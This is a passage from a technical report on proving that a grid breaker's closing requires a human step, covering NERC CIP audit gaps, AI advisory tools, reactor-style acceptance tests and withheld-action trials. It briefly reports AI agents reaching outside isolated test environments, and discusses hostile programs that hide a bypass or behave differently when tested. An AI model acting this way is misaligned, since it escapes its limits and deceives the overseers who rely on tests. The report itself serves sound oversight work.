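It therefore makes sense to keep machine learning out of any software that can affect a critical signal. The manual's arrangement for other frequently updated software would also suit machine learning. Critical software may send such a program status information over a one-way connection, but should accept no data or commands in return. At the station, an AI scheduler could then receive the breaker's status and recommend closing it, but could not send the request to the controller. An operator would have to read the recommendation and enter the command herself.

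### What a civil plant could use

The Department of the Air Force notes that American and European aviation regulators prescribe independent verification, and that the NRC requires it for safety-critical software in nuclear power plants. A civil owner could also cheaply adopt many of the design rules, including the longer data patterns, the one-way connection and the single action that cancels a command.

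The full NSCCA would cost far more. A second organisation has to assemble its own tools, write its own requirements and read the source code, then return when the critical software changes. The owner could not install a manufacturer's urgent update right away, so a known security flaw might stay open for months. An owner with hundreds of identical controllers could spread the cost of one analysis across all of them, as long as they all ran the same program. For a single breaker, the hand-operated contact *K* is almost certainly the better purchase. The analysis is easier to justify if the owner needs to keep remote closing or automatic reclosing.

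Commercial software is a harder problem. For the systems in buildings where staff maintain and store nuclear weapons, the manual exempts software if it is built into a commercial component and can't be modified without the manufacturer's permission, if it has been on sale for at least five years, or if its failure can't affect safety. The first two exemptions apply only if the Air Force uses the product as its designers intended. The built-in software of a protective relay or PLC could easily fit one of these exemptions, so an inspector who copied this part of the manual might exempt the software that can close the breaker. After five years of sales, customers have probably found the common faults, but that is weak evidence that the product has no hidden function.

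The rule for weapon software is stricter. A developer may use commercial or open-source software only if the source code is available and the developer has reviewed all of it. The exception is the real-time operating system, which schedules the program's tasks. Its source code doesn't need review if the system meets other conditions, such as five years on the market and regular fixes. The Air Force has evidently accepted that reviewing all the source code in a nuclear weapon is impractical.

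A civil inspector would often have less access than the Air Force, which can require source code in its contracts before anyone builds the weapon. The station's owner bought a finished relay from a manufacturer that sells the same model to many utilities and has little reason to reveal its code for one of them. The inspector could ask owners to demand access in future contracts, but for equipment already in service she may have to rely on hardware that works even if the relay can't be trusted.

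The Air Force also wants the check to succeed, because an unauthorised launch would be a catastrophe for it. Its checks focus on mistakes and on saboteurs among its suppliers. The program office, which needs its weapon certified, chooses the verifier with the approval of the safety branch, which is part of the same service. Some schedule pressure is inevitable. Segura quotes the head of the weapons safety division promising to help program offices comply "without slowing you down". This shows that the people enforcing the rules also feel responsible for delivery, though it is not evidence of lax checking.

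The station's owner may have a financial reason to keep a bypass path, and a verifier that is independent of the software's developer could still depend on the owner for its next contract. The inspector, or an authority that the owner doesn't control, should therefore appoint the verifier and approve any exceptions. She should also copy the manual's rule that the verifier reports suspected sabotage directly to the safety branch. At the station, the verifier would report it directly to her, before the owner could explain it away.

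## What NERC CIP audits check and what they leave out

If the station's owner runs part of the high-voltage grid in the United States, it probably has to follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which are mandatory security rules, and prove to auditors that it does. No CIP requirement makes a control action depend on a person, so the owner could pass every audit while a program closes the breaker with nobody involved. The owner may still point to these audits when asked for an inspection, and they do produce device lists, network diagrams and access records that would be useful to an inspector.

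### Who writes, approves and enforces the standards

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body, writes the standards. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) reviews and approves them, making them binding on companies that own, operate or use the bulk power system. NERC delegates much of the monitoring to six regional organisations, and FERC can also enforce the standards itself. According to FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025), the commission approved the first eight cyber-security standards in January 2008 and has run its own CIP audits every year since fiscal 2016.

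Only some parts of a NERC CIP standard are enforceable. *CIP Low Impact from the Ground Up 2025 Workshop Presentations* (2025), from ReliabilityFirst, one of the six regional organisations, lists these as the requirements, the clauses on who must comply and the glossary's definitions. It lists the purpose, the background, the technical guidance and the "measures", which are examples of acceptable evidence, as unenforceable. So an owner who ignores guidance about human oversight has not broken a rule.

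### Whether the station is covered

The standards generally cover equipment that runs at 100 kilovolts or more, with some additions and exclusions. One exclusion is for lines that branch from a single point and only supply customers. The data centre's feeder could well qualify for this exclusion, in which case no CIP audit would cover its breaker.

Where the standards do apply, they protect "cyber assets", meaning programmable electronic devices with their software and data. This includes the relay and the controller, but not the spring, the hand switch or the disconnector's crank. FERC explains that a device falls under the main rules if its loss or misuse would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that the grid needs. Having a backup doesn't exempt a device, because the definition ignores redundancy.

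An advisory program is a less clear case. The owner might argue that misusing it could not harm the grid within 15 minutes, since an operator has to act on its advice first. If auditors accepted this argument, the owner would have fewer security duties because of an untested claim that a human has to act.

CIP-002 sorts systems into high, medium and low impact. Only large control centres rate high. For most substations between 200 and 499 kilovolts, the rating depends on a point score. Each line to another transmission station adds 700 points if it runs below 300 kilovolts and 1,300 if it runs at 300 or more. A substation rates medium if it connects to at least three other stations and scores more than 3,000. With a single 345-kilovolt line, the switching station scores 1,300 and rates low, unless another criterion applies. If the owner later linked it to three other stations at 345 kilovolts,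 it would score 3,900 and rate medium.

A station's impact rating largely determines what evidence exists. At low impact, the owner has to list the site but not the devices inside it. The owner must also block unnecessary network access, but this duty excludes time-critical protection and control messages between relays and similar devices, which can move a breaker without anybody acting. FERC (2026) approved a stricter standard for low-impact systems, CIP-003-11, to reduce the risk of compromise, but an inspector would still have to make her own device list. The example below therefore assumes that the station has grown and now rates medium.

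### One audit from notice to findings

The regional organisation gives the owner at least 90 days' notice of a scheduled audit. In its first evidence request, it asks for complete lists of, for example, devices, people with access and recent changes. The auditors then sample these lists and ask for the records behind each sampled item, such as the approval for a particular software update.

FERC's own audits also start with data requests and calls, followed by virtual and on-site visits. Staff interview the owner's technical experts and the employees who do the work, watch them demonstrate their procedures, inspect equipment in the field and observe how the relevant devices function. They also check that the logs, emails and policies the owner submitted are valid.

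Sampling suits an audit of how well an owner generally follows its procedures, but it is much less suitable for finding one bypass path. Suppose the owner has 400 relays and the auditors examine 30 at random. If 40 relays have a fault, the chance that the sample misses all of them is about 4%. If only one relay can close its breaker without a person, the chance of missing it is 370/400, or 92.5%. An inspector can sample breakers to estimate how common bypass paths are, but she has to examine every path at each breaker she samples.

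An auditor at the station might check that the building is locked and that the relay's firmware matches the owner's records. The auditor has no reason under the standards to trace the wires to the coil or ask whether the relay is allowed to reclose the breaker.

Auditors report possible violations, which can lead to penalties and a plan to correct the problem. When setting a penalty, NERC considers the owner's record, whether the owner reported the violation itself and whether its managers tried to conceal anything, according to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026). FERC's staff also make voluntary recommendations. The audits are not public and FERC publishes only an anonymised summary, so an inspector can't look up what auditors found at the station. To see the file, she needs the owner's cooperation or a legal power to demand it.

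### Using the audit file to find bypass paths

The CIP records could help an inspector find two of the station's three bypass paths, the scheduling program and the program in a maintenance session, but they are less useful for finding the third, the relay's reclosing function.

She would start with the CIP-002 records and the device lists the owner keeps to meet the other standards. For each device, she would check whether it can reach the controller or relay, directly or through another device. If it can and it isn't in her fault tree, she has probably missed a command path.

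CIP-005 requires the owner to draw an electronic boundary around its networked systems, record a reason for each kind of traffic allowed across it, and deny everything else. If the recorded reason for a connection is "scheduling", the auditor has found the scheduling program. She should also check connections with harmless reasons, because a firewall may let two computers communicate without distinguishing between their messages. A connection meant for reading a breaker's position might also carry a command to close it. The boundary rules cover only routable network traffic, the kind used on the internet, so an older serial cable can bypass the boundary. Communication links between two separate boundaries are also exempt. The list of permitted connections therefore gives the auditor only a minimum count of command paths.

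Under the same standard, the owner must be able to see which suppliers are connected at any moment, including through automated connections, and disconnect them. The resulting records of remote access may show that a program can also use the maintenance session that the owner described as an engineer's tool.

CIP-007 requires the owner to identify shared and default accounts and the network services that each device needs. Any account that a program uses is worth tracing to see what it can command. Login records are also useful, but the requirement to keep them for at least 90 days applies to control centres, not ordinary substations, so a connection used once a year could easily leave no record.

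CIP-010 requires a configuration baseline, which lists each device's operating system or firmware, applications, custom software, open network ports and security patches. The owner must authorise and document any change to the items listed. In its 2024 audit report, FERC told owners to include all the software they had intentionally installed, even browser extensions. But the baseline does not include a relay's settings, so an engineer could switch on automatic reclosing without changing it. The inspector should ask for the settings file and the controller's program separately.

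*AI Change Management for Utilities*, by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises on these rules, describes the same gap for AI. A supplier can update the model behind a tool and change how the tool behaves without altering any item in the baseline.

CIP-013 covers purchasing. The owner's plan must address how the owner verifies suppliers' software and controls their remote access, so the inspector can use it to learn which outside companies expect to connect. Auditors do not assess contract terms or whether suppliers kept to them. FERC has since told NERC to extend the supply-chain rules to more network-connected equipment.

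The newest of these standards, CIP-015, requires owners to monitor traffic inside the boundary as well as across it. FERC approved it in 2025, but control centres have until October 2028 to comply and other covered sites until October 2030. This monitoring could detect the scheduling program sending a close command at three in the morning. However, owners have to keep data only about activity they judge anomalous, and a program that closes the breaker every night would look normal. The inspector should ask the owner to keep all traffic data for a few weeks before her visit, though it would show only the paths used during that time.

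CIP-006 requires owners to record who enters the building and when, and to keep those records for at least 90 days. If a breaker is recorded as closed by "hand switch" when the door records show nobody inside, either one of the records is wrong or something other than a hand turned the switch.

These records cover only programmable devices. They would not show a wire across the contact *K*, a motor on its knob or a technician pushing the lever on the breaker's mechanism, so the inspector still has to trace the paths back from the spring.

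### Where the rules mention people

The CIP standards mention human action in the clauses on who must comply. When the grid's frequency or voltage falls too far, automatic equipment disconnects customers to save the rest of the system, which is called load shedding. A local distribution company can come under the standards if it has a scheme that sheds 300 megawatts or more under a common control system "without human operator initiation". CIP-002 uses the same phrase in its criteria for a medium rating.

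Under the clause, equipment that sheds load without a person starting it needs better protection but is not forbidden. The phrase still gives an auditor a reason to ask how the shedding starts. If an owner argued that its 400-megawatt scheme fell outside the clause because an operator had to press a button, the auditor would have to check. That is the closest a CIP audit comes to the inspector's question. But the check concerns what the scheme does when it works as intended, and an auditor could accept the operator's button without looking for a second way to start the shedding.

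NERC's glossary defines interactive remote access as access that a person initiates, and excludes communication between systems. An engineer who connects to the station from home therefore has to go through an intermediate computer and prove her identity in at least two ways. The scheduling program does not, because no person initiates its connection. This exemption is reasonable for security, since a program can authenticate itself by other means, but the rule does not require a person to be involved.

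NERC's glossary defines a "system operator" as an individual at certain kinds of control centre who operates the grid, or directs its operation, in real time. It defines an "operating instruction" as a command by operating personnel to change or preserve the state of grid equipment. If a program sends the command to close a breaker, that command is not an operating instruction, so the rules for communicating operating instructions do not apply. One of those rules requires the person receiving a spoken instruction to repeat it back.

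FERC's summary of the glossary defines a control centre as one or more facilities "hosting operating personnel" who monitor and control the grid in real time. Read literally, this excludes a site that runs the same software with nobody in the room, although its equipment might qualify for a rating in another way. An owner who automated the whole room could therefore argue for lighter duties.

Two NERC standards outside the CIP series come a little closer to requiring human control, though neither makes an automatic action wait for a person. One requires that certified operators fill certain real-time posts, and the other makes grid operators plan for shedding load by hand in an emergency.

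The CIP standards require someone to authorise a person's access to a medium-impact system and changes to its baseline. After that, the approved software can close a breaker thousands of times without anyone authorising a closing. No requirement in the current standards sets how recent a human action must be or ties it to a particular control action, so compliance cannot show that a facility's controls require a human action.

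### What FERC's auditors found in 2025 and 2026

FERC's fiscal 2025 audits found that most of the owners' security processes met the requirements, but also found three kinds of problem. First, some owners left small generators out of their calculations when rating a control centre. A centre that controls 1,500 megawatts or more of generation within one interconnection should be rated medium, and auditors found owners with more than 500 small generators that together exceeded 1,700 megavolt-amperes. An owner who underrates a control centre may never create the records an inspector would want.

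Second, owners relied on contractors without checking their work. One owner paid a contractor to make sure all its firewall rules were current and necessary. The contractor didn't, and unnecessary connections stayed open in both directions. This is the most useful finding for an inspector, because the owner showed no sign of wanting to deceive anyone but would still have given her a misleading account of its network.

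The remaining problem FERC's staff found was with cloud services. One owner used a cloud service to run its door-access system, and another used one to verify the identity of people connecting remotely. Neither owner had a written agreement on who was responsible for what, and neither could demonstrate compliance. The standards were not written with cloud services in mind, and the provider usually controls most of the hardware, software and data. An inspector who relied on door records from such a service would be trusting a company she may have no power to question.

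FERC released its fiscal 2026 findings on 13 October 2026. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* reports that some new solar, wind or battery plants were operating commercially before their owners registered them or rated their systems. One plant ran above the registration threshold for more than a year before its owner registered it. Auditors also found two arrangements in which a parent company or a contractor controlled generation for several owners from one place. Together the generators met the criteria for a medium rating, but each owner had rated its own systems low. In such cases, it would be a mistake to trace a command to "the owner's control centre", because the command comes from another company, which may not be registered with NERC.

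In the third finding, staff reported seeing more and more AI tools inside networks covered by CIP. FERC's examples were ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*. Owners generally had the tools under control, but they varied in how they handled the tools' access to systems and sensitive information. The finding concerns that access and is not evidence that chatbots are operating breakers, and FERC's report creates no new standard.

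Ampyx Cyber lists changes to AI tools that should make an owner reconsider its earlier approvals. One is a change to a "human approval point", which determines whether an action stays advisory or becomes operational. Ampyx Cyber suggests evidence that includes the workflow's configuration, the approver's role and any route for exceptions. An inspector would want the same records, but CIP doesn't require an owner to keep them in that form.

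Auditors may look more closely at shared control rooms. According to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan*, NERC's monitoring plan for 2027 has five risk areas instead of seven and puts aggregation of control under security.

### Revised standards for virtual machines

Owners increasingly run several "virtual machines", programs that each behave like a separate computer, on the same hardware. The present rules fit this badly because they mostly assume physical devices and fixed boundaries, as Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) notes. Sharing hardware also complicates an inspector's work, because somebody who administers it may be able to start, copy or replace the program that sends close commands. The administration software therefore belongs in her fault tree even if it never communicates with the breaker.

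FERC's *Order No. 919; Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved eleven revised standards, four new definitions and eighteen revised definitions on 19 March 2026, and took effect on 26 May. Owners do not have to comply yet. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives the compliance date as 1 April 2028, but it also quotes the formula for that date, which is the first calendar quarter that begins 24 months after the order took effect. That seems to give 1 July 2028.

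Several of the revised requirements apply only "per system capability", so an owner may be excused from them if its equipment can't comply. FERC (2026) told NERC to develop clear criteria for this exception, including other ways to reduce the risk. An inspector should ask for a list of every use of the exception at the station, since she particularly needs to know about any controller too old to record who sent a command.

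### What regulators say about AI in control rooms

The December 2025 guidance from CISA, ASD's ACSC and international partners is the most direct official advice. It warns about large language models and recommends that people oversee AI in industrial control systems and that owners build in safe ways for the AI to fail. It also favours sending data out of the control network to an AI without giving the AI a standing connection back. An owner who followed that last recommendation strictly would remove a command path, which an inspector can check. But the guidance is voluntary, so an owner who lets an AI close breakers does not violate a rule by ignoring it.

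NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations discusses these tools mainly as support for system operators and considers the danger of relying on them too much. Auditors can't enforce the paper because it is not a standard.

Since then, most activity has been preparatory. In August, EPRI (2026), the power industry's research institute, announced a project to develop a common way of assessing AI risk, including levels of autonomy and guardrails. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* lists NERC among the founding members. The project could be useful if it required evidence that a tool described as advisory has no route to an actuator, but its framework would be voluntary unless a regulator adopted it.

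Mondaq found that, as of August 2026, no state utility commission had specifically addressed AI in utility operations, and only Arizona had opened a formal examination. It advised power generators to require a person in the loop for safety-critical decisions. In September, New York's regulators began auditing how utilities use AI, Walton reported in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (2026).

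FERC's enforcement staff issued their first compliance guidance on AI in November 2026. According to Baker Botts' *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance On The Use Of* (2026), the guidance concerns energy trading and emphasises that a company remains responsible for market manipulation even if its AI directed the trades. This responsibility does not require a person to approve each trade or each closing of a breaker.

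An owner that connects an AI to its controls must still follow the existing security rules. According to Mondaq, any system with access to protected equipment must meet the rules on access, changes and vulnerability assessment, which may be difficult for a model that its supplier updates often. That difficulty alone might lead an owner to keep AI away from its breakers. This would be a welcome side effect, but the owner could still connect an AI later by completing the required paperwork.

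### A requirement that would test dependence directly

FERC and NERC designed the CIP standards to protect the grid from security incidents, so it would be unfair to call this gap a failure of CIP. Automatic equipment often keeps the grid running. If an auditor marked an owner down for using a relay that recloses a breaker in a second, the grid would become less reliable. The gap matters only if someone offers a clean CIP audit as proof that the facility's controls require a human action.

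Requiring a human step at every breaker would also be a mistake, for the safety reasons that apply to hospitals and blackouts. A better rule would apply only to owners who claim that a breaker requires a human action, and would make them prove it. The following text illustrates such a rule, but it is not a NERC standard and no regulator has proposed it.

*Illustrative requirement.* For each breaker that the owner declares to require a human step, the installed equipment shall permit no closing unless a person has performed that step, for that closing, within the declared time *T*. No human act may serve for two closings. The owner shall:

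1. declare the breaker, the human step, the value of *T* and any exceptions, each written as a condition that an auditor can test;
2. keep a register of every command path that can close the breaker, including wiring and mechanical parts, and show where each path meets the human step;
3. keep approved copies of the relay's settings and the controller's program;
4. repeat the relevant tests after any change to these items, before relying on the declaration again.

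*Illustrative audit steps.* The auditor shall:

1. choose the breakers to examine without telling the owner in advance, and examine every command path at each one;
2. make her own list of paths from the drawings, firewall rules, remote-access records and supplier connections before opening the owner's register, then investigate every difference;
3. set every human event in the fault tree to false, and record a violation if the breaker can still close outside a declared exception;
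4. read the settings and program from the installed devices and compare them with the approved copies;
5. open the cabinet and compare its wiring with the drawing;
6. watch a test in which everybody withholds the human step while each automatic source tries to close the breaker.

One bypass path would be a violation even if nothing had ever used it. The owner could then remove the path, declare it as an exception or withdraw the claim. The station would fail step 3 as it stands but pass with *K* installed, and the auditor would then spend most of their time on the wiring in one cabinet.

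Under the draft, an owner could declare so many exceptions that the remaining claim meant very little, and still pass. The auditor should therefore publish the exceptions with the result, so that nobody mistakes "requires a person, except when the scheduling program is running" for the original claim. The draft also tests only whether a human action is necessary, not whether the technician makes a real decision.

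NERC may not be the right body to adopt such a rule. Its authority might not extend to the data centre's feeder, and its auditors would need skills in wiring and control logic that security audits rarely require. A licence condition or a term in the grid connection contract could impose the same duty on one site without changing the rules for the whole grid.

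## Testing the plant as built

Whether the switching station's breaker can close without a person depends on its as-built configuration, meaning the wiring, firmware and settings actually installed. These can differ from the drawings, because electricians misread drawings and engineers sometimes load the wrong settings file. An inspector can therefore build a correct fault tree from the drawings and still know little about the breaker.

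Records of misoperations give some idea of how often this happens. A grid's protective equipment misoperates when it acts but shouldn't, or should act but doesn't. NERC's *Misoperation Reduction Workshop* (2024) counted 5,976 misoperations between 2019 and 2023. It attributed 1,378 to incorrect settings, 602 to "as-left personnel error" (broadly, a mistake staff left behind after a job), and only 264 to design errors. The categories can overlap, since a design office may have chosen an incorrect setting, and the figures cover protective equipment in general, not specifically closings without a person.

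Owners are supposed to catch such mistakes during commissioning, when they check new or altered equipment before it enters service. FERC and NERC's *Joint Review of Protection System Commissioning Programs* (2021) estimated that commissioning should have caught the causes of 18% to 36% of misoperations. The range is wide because the estimate comes from a sample of records, but even 18% is high for mistakes that somebody had a specific chance to find.

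### Comparing the equipment with the documents

The inspector begins with a walk-down, in which she carries the drawings around the station and accounts for everything attached to the breaker, its cabinet and the controller. She looks mainly for things the drawings don't show, such as a modem, a motor on the knob of *K* or a test set left plugged in. Every company that FERC and NERC reviewed did a final walk-down, but only a few used a written checklist, and people can miss steps without one.

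She should also ask for the isolation log. During a job, staff move test switches and fit temporary wires called jumpers, and the log records who made each change, when, and when they restored the equipment. If an entry has no restoration time, she may find a jumper still in place. One company kept such a log only for high-risk work.

Checking equipment against a drawing proves little if the drawing is wrong. At one generating plant that FERC and NERC describe, staff used outdated drawings showing a cable that an earlier job should have removed. They connected a new relay to that cable, and the protective equipment later acted as though a breaker had failed. An inspector comparing the relay's wiring with the same drawings would probably have found no discrepancy. At the switching station, the inspector should therefore compare the equipment with the drawings she used to build the fault tree,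 and redraw the tree if the equipment differs.

The next step is to trace the wires point to point. With the supplies off, an electrician disconnects each wire at both ends and uses a meter to confirm that the ends belong to the same wire. Doing this for the whole drawing shows that every wire on it exists. The inspector is more worried about a wire that isn't on the drawing, so she also counts the wires at each terminal of the coil. A meter alone could miss an extra wire that runs through an open relay contact, because it would show no connection even though the contact may close later.

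Companies in the review commonly checked a new relay's part number and firmware version. The version number is weak evidence because altered firmware could report the right one. If the manufacturer allows it, the inspector should read out the firmware and the controller's program and compare them bit for bit with the reviewed copies, as the Air Force does. Otherwise, she could ask the owner to reinstall the firmware from a file with the manufacturer's valid signature.

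Settings are easier to compare and, at this station, more likely to matter. In a relay's long settings file, the entry that permits automatic reclosing may differ from the reviewed version by a single character. NERC CIP's configuration baselines don't include these settings. The inspector should read the settings again after all other tests, because testers often change them and may forget to restore them.

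Finally, she records the network traffic to and from the controller for a few weeks, using a device that receives a copy of each message and cannot send any. She then matches the close commands with the breaker's movements. If a command came from a computer that isn't in the fault tree, she has found another command path. When the breaker closed without a command on the network, the signal probably came through the wiring, or through a link that nobody recorded. Encryption may hide what a message contains, but the recording still shows when a computer sent it.

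The owner may wrongly believe that a network is isolated. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had reached other organisations' systems from test environments that were supposed to be isolated. If the owner's diagram shows no connection between the scheduling program and the controller, the inspector should have someone try to send a harmless message from one to the other.

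### A model from reactor licensing

American reactor licensing has a good format for checking a finished plant, called inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC). Each item has three columns: what the designer promised, how to check it, and what result counts as a pass. The parties agree on the pass mark before construction, so the owner can't lower it after seeing the result.

The format has legal force. According to the Federal Register (2012), a combined licence, which covers both building and operating a reactor, must contain the ITAAC that are "necessary and sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" that the plant conforms to its licence and the law. Before the plant may operate, the NRC must find that it meets the acceptance criteria. The rules in eCFR require the owner to send the NRC enough information to demonstrate that the checks took place and the plant passed.

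Outsiders can also follow the process, and CIP audits offer them nothing comparable. NRC's *Inspections, Tests, Analyses, and Acceptance Criteria (ITAAC)* explains that an owner with unfinished items 225 days before it plans to load fuel must give notice of how it will complete them. Members of the public can use that notice to decide whether to request a hearing.

The *AP1000 Design Control Document*, for a Westinghouse reactor, has an item on manual actuation in the diverse actuation system, a backup that can shut the reactor down if the main protection system fails. The first row below paraphrases that item, and the second is an invented item for the switching station.

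| Item | Design commitment | Inspections, tests, analyses | Acceptance criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP1000, item 2.c | Operators can shut down the reactor and start selected safety functions by hand, without the main protection system or the backup's own signal processing | Disconnect power to the main protection system and any control-room multiplexers, disable the outputs of the backup's signal processing, and operate the manual controls | Breakers open in the supply to the control rods' drive equipment; output signals appear for the other functions |
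| Switching station (illustrative) | The breaker cannot close electrically unless a technician turns *K* for that closing | Leave every automated source working and send close commands from each while nobody turns *K*; then turn *K* | The breaker stays open until the technician turns *K* |

The AP1000 test is well designed for its purpose. The computers are off, so the manual controls must have opened the breakers, and a pass proves that a person can act without those computers. It doesn't show that shutdown depends on a person. Another item in the same table requires the backup system to shut the reactor down automatically, and a reactor that couldn't do so would be more dangerous.

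To prove that a person must act, the tester has to leave the machines on and remove the person. The plant passes only if nothing happens, whichever machine sends the command.

The AP1000 document contains a test that passes only if an action fails. The reactor's protection system has several redundant channels, and the design forbids operators to bypass two of them at once. Testers put one channel in bypass and then try to bypass another, and the system passes if it blocks the second bypass. This gives an inspector a precedent for requesting a negative test at the switching station, although the document calls for only "an attempt" and the station would need more than one.

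Some of the other items would be poor models. For example, one criterion is met if a report "exists and concludes" that certain manual controls take priority over ordinary on-screen controls. This may be reasonable for a property that engineers can establish only by analysis. At the station, the criterion should refer to the breaker's contacts, because somebody could wire the circuit differently after a report had reached the right conclusion about it.

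### Precedents for withholding the human step

In what this report calls a withheld-action test, people withhold the human step and try to trigger the operation through every automated source. Railways already do something similar. Many American locomotives have an alerter, which sounds a warning unless the driver responds in time. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Alerters* requires staff to test it before the locomotive leaves its initial terminal. They let the warning run out, and the brakes must then apply.

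A single trial of the alerter is fairly convincing, because the lack of a human response makes something happen. At the station, a trial succeeds when the breaker doesn't move, which is weaker evidence because the breaker could stay still for many other reasons, such as an uncharged spring or a command that never arrived.

In principle, grid owners also test that their circuits don't do anything they shouldn't. FERC and NERC describe functional testing, in which technicians work each contact, fuse and test switch in the paths that open and close a breaker. They check that the desired response occurs and no undesired one does, ideally trying every combination. Many highlight the circuit drawing as they go, so untested parts stay white. The review's recommendations are voluntary, however, and one company didn't require functional testing after minor changes to control circuits, even though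 a minor change would be enough to bypass *K*.

The mandatory maintenance rules require less. NERC's *Reliability Standard PRC-005-6* requires owners to verify, at least once every 12 years, each path that can trip a breaker, unless the circuit monitors itself. For ordinary automatic reclosing, owners must check the relay's settings, inputs and outputs, but they only have to test the control circuit to verify that it doesn't send a premature close command. A relay set to reclose with nobody present would therefore pass if it did so on time.

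A test can easily miss part of a circuit. In 1994, Detroit Edison discovered that its tests at the Fermi 2 reactor had covered two portions of a pump's starting circuit but not the wires joining them. The tests had also never verified that a particular breaker would not close when its supply voltage was too low, and staff hadn't separately tested each path that could start an emergency generator. The NRC's *Testing of Safety-Related Logic Circuits* (1996) reported similar gaps at other plants. The omitted portions were probably very small, and the NRC knew of no case in which such a gap had left a safety system unavailable during an event. It still asked every reactor owner to compare its drawings with its test procedures, including parallel logic, interlocks and bypasses. Small omissions matter more to an inspector looking for a bypass, because a single untested path could be one.

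### A withheld-action test at the switching station

Suppose the owner has installed *K*, the hand-operated contact in series with the coil. The test would go as follows.

1. *Make it safe.* Staff open the disconnector and padlock it. They also isolate the feeder, because the data centre's generators could send power back along it. The breaker can now move without connecting anything. They log every temporary change.
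2. *Show that the breaker can close.* With the spring charged, an operator sends a close command and a technician turns *K*. If the breaker doesn't close, the inspector finds out why before going on. Staff then open it again and let the spring recharge.
3. *Withhold the human step.* Everyone moves away from *K* and from the lever on the mechanism, and a witness watches both. People may still run programs and test equipment.
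4. *Try each automated source.* The inspector feeds the scheduling program a low electricity price, so that the program itself decides to close the breaker. Next, a program commands the controller's output through a maintenance session. For the relay, a technician first closes the breaker using *K* and lets go, and a test set then imitates a fault, so that the relay opens the breaker and tries to reclose it. Finally, all three sources try at once.
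5. *Measure at the breaker.* Recorders show the voltage on the supply side of *K* and the current in the coil, and an electrician checks the breaker's main contacts. In a valid clean trial, the close command reaches *K*, no current flows in the coil and all three poles stay open.
6. *Turn *K* with the same source active.* The breaker should close, which confirms that the lack of a human step was what had kept it open.
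7. *Repeat in each operating mode and after a restart.*
8. *Put everything back.* Staff remove the test leads and jumpers, close out the log and walk the equipment down again. The inspector rereads the settings.

If the station still had no *K*, the scheduling program would close the breaker in the first trial. The inspector could then end the test, because one unattended closing is enough to refute the claim that a human action is required.

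Engineers often put a dangerous system into a harmless arrangement for testing, as in the first step. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Post-installation and Post-maintenance Testing* describes a reactor pump that normally injects a chemical into the reactor. For a test, workers reposition valves so that the pump draws from a small tank and returns the liquid to it. But a safe arrangement can also change how the equipment behaves. With the disconnector open, the station's relay may detect no voltage on the line and not reclose for that reason alone, so the breaker would seem to pass the test. The test set therefore has to supply the voltages and currents that the relay would receive in service.

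An owner might propose a shorter test that measures only the controller's output. Testing in segments is common and often sensible, but the Fermi case shows that testers can miss the wires between two segments. In this test, the most important wire is the few centimetres between *K* and the coil. Measuring at the controller would not test that wire, and neither would checking the breaker symbol on the operator's screen, because its colour may be set by the last command.

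Operating modes matter because a bypass may work in only one of them. One company in FERC and NERC's review tested its protective equipment against two kinds of fault and could have missed a problem that appeared only under other kinds. Suppose the station has four modes: remote control, local control, maintenance, and control from the owner's backup centre. Testing three automated sources in each mode, both during a long run and just after a restart, takes 24 trials. Both conditions are worth testing because a controller may briefly switch on an output as it starts up, while a restart can erase a stored permission that would have closed the breaker an hour later.

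The feeder would probably be out of service for a day or two. That is a real expense for the data centre, but the owner could schedule the test for a period of planned maintenance.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the inspector ran many trials under conditions chosen at random, and the breaker never closed. If the probability of a bypass closing it in any one trial is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is

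(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean trials, the bound is about 1%.

The 300 trials would still not have ruled out a 1% chance that a close command takes effect without a person. If the scheduling program sends three close commands a day, or about 1,100 a year, that chance would mean about 11 such closings a year.

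Repeating the same trial adds even less. If a program always gives the same output for the same inputs, the inspector learns no more from 300 identical trials than from one. The bound holds only if conditions vary across trials as they do in service.

It also doesn't protect against a path that opens only under a rare condition. Suppose the breaker can close by itself during one minute each year, while the controller switches to its backup processor. A trial at a random minute has a 1 in 525,600 chance of landing on that minute, and 300 such trials would have about a 99.9% chance of missing it. The bound would be correct, since *p* is below 1%, but the breaker would still close without a person every year. If the path opens only during a severe storm and all the trials take place in fine weather, the bound doesn't cover it at all.

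Testing is even less reliable when somebody chooses the condition that opens the bypass. An owner or a hostile program that controls the bypass can keep it shut throughout the test and open it the next day. The trials then aren't a random sample of anything relevant, and even a million of them would not help. Equipment that detects a test and behaves differently during it causes the same problem.

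The 24 trials at the station would give a bound of only about 12% if the inspector treated them as random. But she chose them to cover every source and mode she knew about, and their value depends on what holds the breaker open. With *K* in series, each trial confirms that a gap in the wiring stops the current, and the gap works the same way whatever date or hidden instruction triggered the command. A few trials and a careful inspection of the wires around the coil are therefore strong evidence. If the owner relies on a key switch read by software, the same 24 trials are much weaker evidence, and the inspector also needs the proof about the program.

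### When nobody was there

An inspector may not need to run a withheld-action test if the facility has already carried out the critical operation during a strike, an evacuation or an unattended shift. That may be enough to reject the owner's claim that the operation requires a human action.

The auditor first has to establish that nobody was running the plant. In July 2012, Con Edison, New York City's electricity company, locked out more than 8,000 union workers for nearly four weeks. Managers took over their work, and the power stayed on. The lockout showed that the company could replace its usual staff for a while, which matters to anyone relying on those workers to refuse an order, but it didn't show that the grid could run without people.

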